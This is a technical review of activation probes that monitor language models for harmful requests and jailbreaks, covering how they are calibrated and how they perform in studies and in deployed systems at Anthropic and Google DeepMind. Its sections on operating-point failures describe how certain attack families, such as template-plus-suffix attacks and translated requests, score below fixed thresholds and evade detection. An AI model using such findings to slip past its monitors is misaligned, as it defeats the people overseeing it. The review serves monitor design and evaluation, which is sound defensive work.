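An operator who transfers a probe to a distilled model could keep its weights but would have to recalibrate its threshold. The transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but benign prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models, although AUROC hardly changed. The evidence covers two model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, and one distillation recipe.

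### Matched pairs

Schwarz used 450 pairs of requests, each made up of a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. For instance, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them all. The main set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs, and the other three sets have 120, 217 and 43.

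The main probes were mean-difference directions fitted to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, using the maximum of each activation coordinate over the tokens. Another 100 prompts from each source served to choose the layer and set the threshold, which let through only the lowest-scoring 5% of harmful prompts. Schwarz then froze everything. On the remaining 320 AdvBench prompts and XSTest's 250 safe ones, AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999, and the probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts. Twin-70 gave very different results, shown here with those of logistic regressions trained on the same data:

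| Model | Mean difference: AUROC | TPR | FPR | Logistic: AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0.799 | 52.9% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.834 | 62.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0.893 | 50.0% | 1.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.871 | 67.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0.874 | 42.9% | 2.9% |

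The mean-difference probes had high false-positive rates. On Llama, they flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. On the three other sets, false-positive rates ranged from 46.5% to 100%.

Within a pair, though, the harmful request usually scored higher, in 83% to 93% of cases. This is compatible with a much lower AUROC because the two members of a pair tend to score high or low together. If their scores have correlation ρ, the Gaussian formula becomes

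share of pairs in the right order = Φ( d′ / √(2(1 − ρ)) )

For Llama, an AUROC of 0.701 and a share of 0.829 imply that ρ is about 0.7. Across the five models, ρ ranges from roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so about half or more of the variation in scores comes from what the two requests have in common, such as their topic. An operator sees only one request of the pair, so they can't subtract the shared part.

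Moving the threshold removes only some of the errors. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%. That is about what one would expect from the AUROCs, so the errors come mostly from the ranking rather than the threshold.

Some of the false alarms may be due to length. Twin-70's requests have 20 to 38 words, while most XSTest prompts are much shorter. The maximum of a coordinate can rise but not fall as a prompt gets longer, which may add to the scores of long harmless requests. The study doesn't separate the effects of length and topic.

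Logistic regression made the opposite error, flagging few legitimate requests but missing a third to more than half of the harmful ones. It ranked harmful requests above legitimate ones more reliably on every model. The nonlinear classifiers did not improve on it, because added flexibility can't help a classifier learn a distinction it doesn't need to fit its training data. Support-vector machines with a curved boundary had AUROCs of 0.726 to 0.803, and small neural networks had AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.876.

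Text-only classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts fell further, to AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567, while the logistic probes scored 0.799 to 0.893. This is good evidence that activations contain information that word counts do not, even when the training data are poor.

### Whether the training contrast was too easy

The activations may contain information about harmfulness that the probes didn't learn to use because telling AdvBench from Alpaca is too easy to require it. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. But they report this only for the original datasets, on which word counts also do well, and not for the harmless rewrites that fooled the probes.

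In a more direct test, Schwarz trained logistic regressions on some of the Twin-70 pairs and tested them on others, reaching AUROCs of 0.986 to 0.995 on three models. Without retraining, the same probes scored 0.939 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs. A linear probe can thus separate these harmful and legitimate requests very well once it has been trained on examples of the distinction. These probes also read a different token and layer from the earlier ones and used each model's chat format, so comparing the two doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on matched pairs.

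Text-only classifiers also recovered with matched labels, and word counts reached an AUROC of 0.955 on Twin-70 after training on only about 56 pairs. The pairs must therefore contain strong patterns in wording, perhaps because legitimate requests tend to mention reviewing, moderating or authorisation. A probe trained on them may have learned a better list of keywords. The activation probes still had a higher AUROC, but in a separate analysis, adding activation-based predictions to a text-based model brought no measurable gain. Training a word-count classifier on Twin-70 and testing it on the other sets would help show how much of the recovery depends on such wording.

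Training on matched pairs may not be the only remedy. Schwarz also fitted a form of linear discriminant analysis, which corrects for correlations between coordinates, to about 3,000 reference requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories. Without training on the pairs, it reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on Twin-70. With a threshold set on other reference requests, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 16% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, it caught 81% to 91% and flagged 5% to 14%. These results are far better than those of the AdvBench probes, but Schwarz chose the method for this test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well.

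Studies of related probes have found similar results. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts misclassified 94.5% of chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions. When the training data included both formats in both classes, the error fell to 7.2%. But the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the new probe could have learned to recognise the sources. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe for malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output flagged 80% of outputs that were identical except that they lacked the instructions. The paper's remedy is to add these clean outputs to the training data as negatives.

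The OR-Bench results are a reason for caution. XSTest is a contrast set, so Tsatsos had already trained on the kind of data the reply recommends. The probes generalised to new prompt types within XSTest, but their AUROC fell by 0.09 to 0.24 on the OR-Bench prompts, which other people had built using a different method. Schwarz's test of matched training was easier in one respect, because every category of request in the test folds also appeared in training. It is still unclear whether a probe trained on pairs about malware could correctly classify requests about poisons.

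The labels also limit the conclusions. No second person labelled the pairs. A language model that judged each request separately agreed with 94.2% of Schwarz's labels, and removing the pairs on which it disagreed changed AUROC by at most 0.023. But it judged the two requests in a pair to have the same form only 72% of the time, so differences in phrasing may have helped the matched-trained probes. Whether a request is legitimate also depends partly on facts outside the prompt. A probe can detect that a user claims to be authorised to analyse a piece of malware, but it cannot check the claim.

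## Tests of fixed thresholds on new kinds of traffic

The probes that Tsatsos and Schwarz built ranked requests less well on prompts from new sources, and their thresholds were poorly set for those prompts. Even a probe that ranks new traffic as well as before can raise several times as many false alarms as its builder intended, because the scores have shifted and the threshold is fixed.

### How the alarm rate can change while the ranking holds

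Suppose a new source of prompts shifts all activations by the same vector δ, perhaps because the operator has added a system prompt. Every score then changes by w·δ. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a different share of the prompts scores above the fixed threshold. Standardisation can make the change large. If a coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the training prompts and the new format raises it by 0.5, its standardised value rises by 5.

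The invented scores below show this for a probe that flags everything above 1.5.

| Traffic | Benign scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | FPR | TPR | Best TPR without false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All scores 2 higher | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All scores 2 lower | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
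| Classes overlap | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1.2, 2.5, 4 | 0.63 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The second and third rows are threshold failures, and moving the threshold to 3.5 and −0.5 respectively makes the probe perfect again. The last row is a ranking failure, which no threshold can fix. The false-positive rate alone does not distinguish the two kinds of failure, since it is 50% in both the second row and the last. The operator needs some labelled harmful prompts from the new traffic to tell them apart.

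A probe can also have a high AUROC and still miss an attack type whose prompts score just below the threshold. Suppose every prompt of one type gets the same score, which is higher than the scores of 88% of benign prompts. The AUROC for this type is then 0.88. With the threshold set for an FPR of 5%, the probe catches none of these prompts, though it would catch all of them once the FPR exceeded 12%.

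### Thresholds from curated prompts on real users' requests

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds carry over from curated prompts to real ones. They tested several jailbreak detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One detector was a linear probe, an L2-penalised logistic regression with C = 1. They trained it on 800 benign prompts from Dolly, Alpaca and OR-Bench and 800 malicious ones, mostly from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on these 1,600 prompts, which included none of the attacks used for testing.

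They then set the threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 other Dolly prompts and applied it to 500 real user prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat. For comparison, they also set thresholds on about 1,000 separate ToxicChat prompts. The detection rates below are averages over twelve jailbreak families.

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold at 5% | Detection, ToxicChat threshold at 1% | Mean AUROC |
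|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.950 |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.938 |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% | 0.881 |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% | 0.889 |

On ToxicChat, the Dolly thresholds produced 2.5 to 4 times as many false alarms as intended. If benign scores are Gaussian, an upward shift of only 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations would produce this increase. Sampling error is unlikely to explain it, because calibrating on 200 prompts would rarely push the false-alarm rate above 9%.

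They suggest that Dolly prompts score unusually low because the probe had trained on other Dolly prompts, but this is probably only part of the explanation. A simple baseline that measures how improbable a text is, and uses no benign training prompts, also had a false positive rate of 12% to 17% on ToxicChat with a threshold set on Dolly prompts. Real users' prompts seem to differ from curated instructions in ways that affect many kinds of score.

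The ToxicChat thresholds brought the FPR on new ToxicChat prompts to about 3% to 5% for the 5% target, and to 0.4% to 1.2% for the 1% target. But at the 5% target, detection fell by 20 to 36 percentage points compared with the Dolly thresholds, because much of the earlier detection had depended on accepting the excess false alarms.

The linear probe's average detection rates at the 1% false-alarm target are close to what its AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95 imply. For the four models, in the order of the table, the Gaussian formula gives detection rates of 50%, 44%, 26% and 27%, and the measured rates are 36%, 42%, 29% and 19%. Tehabsim and colleagues use the contrast between low detection and high AUROC to argue against relying on AUROC, but even an AUROC of 0.95 is too low for an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms.

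These figures count attack prompts and don't measure how much harm was prevented. The researchers manually checked 40 replies that HarmBench's grader had labelled harmful and found actionable harm in only three.

### Attack families that fall below the threshold

Individual attack families can deviate much further from the formula. SAA is an attack that wraps a request in a template and adds an optimised suffix. At the 5% target, the linear probe had these results on it:

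| Model | AUROC on SAA | Detection | Detection by the Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.882 | 0.2% | 51% |
| Llama-3 | 0.586 | 0% | 9% |
| Mistral | 0.968 | 46.6% | 84% |
| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0% | 52% |

On Llama-3, the probe fails at ranking, scoring SAA prompts barely higher than ordinary ones. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, the attacks score higher than most benign prompts, but enough benign prompts score higher still to keep the attacks under the threshold. SAA is the attack family on which MTK's scores were close together, and the linear probe's probably are too. On Llama-2, the probe caught almost none of the SAA prompts with the ToxicChat threshold, but it must have caught at least 45% with the Dolly threshold, because its average over twelve attack families could not otherwise have reached 95.4%.

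Tehabsim and colleagues call the high-AUROC cases "operating-point failures". Recalibration fixes them only if the operator accepts more false alarms. At the FPR the operator will tolerate, too many benign prompts score higher than the attack, so the remedy is a better probe or a second detector. The text-improbability baseline caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% target, but it caught only 9% to 17% of attacks on average.

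The full breakdown by family covers MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, not the linear probe. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.902 on requests translated into Zulu but caught only 3.4% of them at the 5% target. On Mistral, it had an AUROC of 0.925 on AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates automatically, but caught only 10.8%. The problem extends beyond MTK. Of 16 combinations of model and detector that read internal signals, 11 had an AUROC of at least 0.85 on at least one family of 50 or more prompts while catching less than 20% of that family.

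The researchers also tested whether MTK missed SAA because it had no similar reference prompts. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious references with SAA-format prompts from outside the test set and recalibrated the threshold.

| Model | SAA caught, before → after | Other eleven families caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% → 71% | 61% → 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
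| Mistral | 44% → 32% | 47% → 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% |

Replacing the same references with ordinary malicious prompts did not raise SAA detection on any model, so the SAA format made the difference. The change also reduced detection of the other families on every model, and on Mistral it had the opposite of its intended effect, possibly because MTK flags prompts with unusual patterns of similarity to the references rather than measuring how malicious they look. A linear probe has no reference prompts at run time, but its training prompts determine its weights. Adding SAA prompts to its training set could have similar side effects, although this experiment did not test that.

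Even randomly redrawing MTK's reference set for Mistral, with everything else fixed, made SAA detection range from 0% to 100%. MTK's released seeds ranked first or second of about 50 by mean AUROC, so results from those seeds alone give an incomplete picture of its performance. Across the runs with different seeds, MTK always caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family.

### New datasets, coding sessions and typing errors

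Thresholds can fail much more badly when the new traffic has an unfamiliar format. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained linear probes on the last token of the user's turn in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 29 datasets of ordinary requests and attacks, left out one dataset at a time, and kept the threshold at p = 0.5. These are the false-positive rates on some of the benign datasets:

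| Dataset left out | Content | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | ordinary instructions | 0.5% |
| Enron | office email | 25.5% |
| OpenOrca | reasoning tasks | 39.1% |
| xLAM | requests involving tools | 92.7% |
| APIGen-MT | longer conversations involving tools | 99.6% |

The linear probe also caught every attack in InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, when that set was held out. Its results on benign tool use suggest it was mostly detecting the format.

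The linear probe also ranked examples less accurately on left-out datasets. Its AUROC was 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation but averaged 0.814 on the seven left-out datasets that contain both classes. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports a similar pattern, with AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in cross-validation than on left-out datasets.

Even when David and colleagues set a new threshold for each of the seven datasets at an FPR of 1%, the average TPR was 38.9%, compared with 97.4% in cross-validation. TPR on individual datasets ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%. The lowest figure comes from a dataset with only about 50 benign prompts, too few to set a threshold at 1% FPR reliably.

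A fixed threshold can also be too high for new traffic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent network, not a linear probe, to score every token of long sessions in which a model uses tools. They set its thresholds so that at most 5% of benign validation sessions would raise an alarm. The network then flagged 5.4% of benign test sessions from the same sources but only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions. An operator serving mainly programmers could lower the thresholds and catch more misuse within the same 5% limit.

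The same network flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless single requests about cybersecurity. Alarm rates are comparable only between inputs of similar length, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 5% target, which applied to whole sessions averaging about 19 scored passages. If false alarms on different passages were independent, 5% per session would mean about 0.3% per passage. The rate on single requests was therefore about twenty times what the session target suggests, probably because these requests come from a test designed to provoke false refusals.

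Ordinary typing errors make a probe rank prompts less accurately, in a way that is easy to overlook. David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test prompt, such as a neighbouring key in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even with a new threshold for the altered prompts. The Gaussian formula predicts a drop from 96% to 87% for these AUROC values, so the small loss of AUROC is enough to explain most of the fall in TPR.

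The loss occurs because the probe reads the last token, which makes it sensitive to typos at the end of a prompt. A typo rotates the activation vector at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect fades to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.9. Adding a neutral suffix of about 30 tokens and retraining the probe to read at the end of the suffix reduced it to 0.6. When every second word contained a typo, averaging helped less, reducing the loss from 6.9 points to 4.5.

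### Choosing the layer and the penalty for unfamiliar prompts

Probe builders usually choose a layer by its performance on familiar data. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on their training set. This keeps the choice from biasing the test results, but the best layer for familiar prompts may not be the best for new ones. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which studies probes for a model's uncertainty, most layers performed about equally well on familiar data, but on new tasks performance fell more for early and final layers than for middle ones.

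Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found that how robust a probe appears depends on how its layer is chosen. They trained logistic regressions with C = 1 to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones in textbook style, then tested them on versions rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average when they used the test questions to pick the best layer for each style. It fell by 0.160 when they chose the layer from textbook-style data alone, as a builder without examples of the new traffic would have to.

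The threshold was even less stable. For one model, the probability cut-off that maximised Youden's index ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each style had only 200 test examples.

A mean-difference probe at the same layer beat logistic regression by an average of 0.07 AUROC on clinical notes, the hardest style. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that the L2 penalty makes the logistic probe fit textbook style too closely. But a stronger L2 penalty brings a probe closer to the mean difference, so the penalty at C = 1 may instead have been too weak. Refitting with smaller values of C would test this.

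*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared the two ways of choosing a layer, but its numbers are not evidence for either, because Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and now states that the paper's empirical results are "not supported". The probes were meant to detect attacks that put the opening words of a compliant answer into the model's reply. For Mistral-7B, the paper reported that a probe on layer 1, chosen by AUROC on the training data, detected 64% of successful attacks with unfamiliar templates. A probe on layer 11, chosen for its performance on unfamiliar templates, detected 91%. A builder who has several attack templates or datasets can still hold some out to choose the layer and C, and keep others for the final test.

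### Batch size and numerical precision

Scores can also change when the traffic stays the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. On graphics processors, that order can depend on how many requests are processed together (the batch size). An operator may also run the model in a less precise number format than the one the builder used.

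Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether this matters for probes. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and three number formats. It trained 768 probes, a third of them logistic regressions, to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam. Khatri then compared decisions on the same examples across different runs:

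| Where the probe reads | Decisions that changed, all examples | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding rarely changed a probe's decision directly. It mattered mainly when two tokens were almost equally likely and rounding changed which one the model chose, because the model then wrote a different text. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 25% of examples had different tokens by the 20th position when only the batch size changed. In 32-bit precision, changing the batch size altered no tokens and none of 201,960 probe decisions. When two runs produce different replies, the probe's decisions may differ without either being wrong, because it is scoring different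 texts.

The changes went in both directions about equally often. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points and the TPR at 1% FPR by at most 0.34 points, far less than the effects of new traffic. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they use strict thresholds and are applied to harder cases. A builder can measure this sensitivity by scoring the calibration set twice under the operator's settings and counting the decisions that change.

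### What recalibration can repair

Setting a new threshold on benign prompts from the new traffic corrects a general shift in scores and requires a manageable amount of data. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the actual false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, which is consistent with the rates of 0.4% to 1.2% that Tehabsim and colleagues measured. A 0.1% target requires at least 3,000 prompts.

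The source of the calibration prompts matters more than their number. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of prompts, MTK produced fewer false alarms on real users' requests when its threshold was set on ToxicChat than when it was set on Dolly. Thresholds also carried over better, though still imperfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either. The operator's own traffic is therefore the best source of calibration prompts.

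Making a threshold stricter is a poor substitute for calibrating it on representative data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts, not activations. Its threshold was strict enough to give no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 8% of harmless replies from one model and 36% from the other. For the model with the 8% rate, the strict threshold had also cut the number of real problems detected from 11 of 19 to one.

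Unlabelled traffic can be used to set the threshold if harmful requests are much rarer than the target false positive rate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the target is 1%, the harmful requests barely affect the threshold. If one in 1,000 is harmful and the target is 0.1%, the highest-scoring 0.1% may consist largely of harmful requests, and the new threshold would then miss many of them. In that case, someone has to check the top-scoring requests by hand and remove the harmful ones before setting the threshold.

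A single threshold can also meet the overall FPR target while wrongly flagging a large share of some users' requests. Suppose that 90% of benign traffic is ordinary chat, with scores centred on 0, and 10% is tool use, with scores centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. An overall FPR of 5% puts the threshold at about 4, which flags half of all harmless tool requests and almost no harmless chat. If harmful chat requests have scores centred on 2, with the same standard deviation, the probe catches only about 2% of them. A separate threshold that flags 5% of harmless chat would catch 64%. Alfano and colleagues use separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies for a similar reason.

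Changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that ranks harmful prompts poorly against benign ones, as Schwarz found on matched pairs. Benign calibration prompts cannot reveal this problem because they provide no information about the TPR, so the operator also needs recent examples of each attack family. A modest number is enough to detect a very low TPR. If a probe catches none of 50 independent prompts from a family, its TPR on that family is below 6% with 95% confidence.

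## Reports from probes in deployed systems

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI have each published an account of a probe built to monitor one of their own models. These accounts are observational and rely on data that outsiders can't obtain. Each company changed the probe, the training data and the monitored model together, so the results show how well the whole system worked but not which choice made it work. The accounts also cover conditions that the controlled studies did not, such as a month of live traffic and prompts of nearly a million tokens.

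### Anthropic's probe over all layers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that checks conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores the reply while the model writes it, so an alarm can stop the reply partway through. At each token t, it joins the activations from all layers into one vector and computes the usual linear score zₜ.

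The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless question, and only one may turn harmful. If every token counted equally in the loss, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a probability of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to deal with this.

They first smoothed the scores by averaging each one with those of the 15 tokens before it:

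z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The smoothing keeps a single stray token from dominating.

They then weighted each token's cross-entropy by a softmax of the smoothed scores:

aₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

L = Σₜ aₜ · CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

Here CE is the cross-entropy of one token and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. A lower temperature concentrates the loss on the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose an exchange has three smoothed scores, −3, −3 and 2. The last one gets about 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 under equal weights, because the low scores at the opening now add very little to it. If the exchange is benign, the loss is 2.10 instead of 0.74. This heavier penalty suits a monitor that runs during the reply, because one false alarm cuts off everything that follows. The score is still a weighted sum of activations, but the token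 weights now depend on the scores, so fitting the probe is no longer a convex problem, unlike fitting an ordinary logistic regression.

In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the moving average.

The training exchanges were synthetic. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each one with a probability of being harmful, although yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve the probe.

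The researchers tested on about 7,000 exchanges written by people whom Anthropic had paid to attack its models. They kept only exchanges from people whose work Anthropic had never used for training, which is stricter than holding out individual exchanges. They set each threshold so that the detector would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

At that threshold, the probe, which here read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, missed harmful replies to about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a dedicated classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did, and setting the threshold on general chat does not control how often this happens.

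Probes that used only some of the layers missed more attacks, as did probes trained without the smoothing or without the softmax weights. A probe trained with neither did worst.

### The cascade and a month of live traffic

Anthropic had suggested in 2025 that a probe could serve as the first stage of a cascade, in which a cheap detector passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one. The 2026 system works this way. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

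z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

A probe works well as the first stage of a cascade because its threshold can be much lower than if it ran alone. By the Gaussian formula, a probe that catches 90% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 5.5% would catch about 42% at an FPR of 0.1%. Combining the two detectors' scores also helps if they make different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attack exchanges less similarly than two dedicated classifiers did.

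From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged.

The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

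| System | Relative compute | Production queries flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

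The probe saves compute at both stages of the cascade. Without it, the first classifier used about 77% of the compute, and the second used the remaining 6.4 units on about 10% of the traffic. With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of the traffic instead of 10%, which leaves 6.4 × 0.55 = 3.5 units.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the measured rates of all three other systems. Even if the new system were no more robust than the oldest one, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The protected model, the rewards for attackers and some of the questions also changed between tests. The data support the claim that the probe system is roughly as robust as its predecessors and uses a small fraction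 of the compute, but they don't establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that it is the most robust.

The paper also compares the new system's 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. But its rebuilt version of that first design had a flag rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems flagged less than the new one, so the probe has not reduced refusals.

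Since nearly all traffic is benign, 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the system's FPR. The TPR cannot be worked out from this figure, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system let through. Outsiders cannot inspect the flagged queries to see how many were harmful, and the paper gives no rule for the production thresholds. The older systems provide some evidence of how thresholds transfer to production. Anthropic set their thresholds for 0.1% refusals on WildChat, and they flagged 0.036% to 0.073% of production queries. The flag rate was thus lower in production than on WildChat, whereas thresholds set on Dolly had produced far too many false alarms on real users' requests.

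Adaptive attackers remain a problem. Experts still found universal attacks on the cascade that had no probe, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little against adaptive attackers.

### Google DeepMind's deliberately mismatched splits

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use activations from one layer, halfway through the model, and score only the prompt. They were trained on a small set of 3,175 examples, of which 41 were attacks spread over several turns.

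The researchers made the training, validation and test data differ on purpose, and no prompt appears in more than one split. They also weighted each type of error.

| Prompts | Weight | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | 50 | yes | yes, not about coding | yes, about coding |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | 50 | no | no | yes |
| Benign requests about cybersecurity | 2 | yes | no | yes |
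| Short attacks | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks over several turns | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 5 | no | no | yes |
| Attacks reworded to evade detection | 5 | no | no | yes |

The threshold is the one that minimises the weighted average of the error rates on the validation data:

Σᵢ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Only two rows of the table have validation data, so in practice the rule minimises 50 · FPR + 5 · FNR, where FNR is the share of attacks missed. A one-point rise in the false alarm rate therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in the share of attacks missed. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an operator using this rule treats one missed attack as equal to about 1,000 false alarms.

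Kramár and colleagues use the same formula to summarise performance on the test data, with a stated weight of 5 for missed attacks. However, recomputing the results from the separate error rates gives the published figures with a weight of 2, not 5. The weight changes which linear probe has the lower error. In the published figures, a probe that averages over the prompt has an error of 6.2%, against 8.6% for one that uses a moving average. With a weight of 5, the errors are about 12.3% and 8.5%.

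The very long prompts separated the designs most clearly. The benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Test error as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
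| Same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
| Highest attention-weighted window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

In prompts this long, averaging the probe's scores over all positions almost eliminates the signal from a short harmful request. Taking the highest moving average solves that problem but gives benign text far more chances to cause a false alarm. If positions were independent, keeping the FPR at 1% on such a prompt would require a false alarm at no more than about one position in 90 million. The moving-average probe also flagged 75% of the benign multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

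The better designs pass each token's activations through a small neural network before scoring, so they are no longer linear probes, and they look for evidence within a short stretch of text. The one that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It does this with ten separate sets of learned weights. Ordinary attention, which has no such windows, worked when trained on long prompts, but at 22 times the training cost.

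AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The final design also uses extreme values, namely the highest and lowest value of each learned feature across the prompt.

The comparison is partly unfair to linear probes because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training settings for larger probes. On a set of public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.944. Better fitting might close some of the gap on short attacks. It is very unlikely to fix probes that average activations over long prompts, where the signal is too diluted for any choice of weights.

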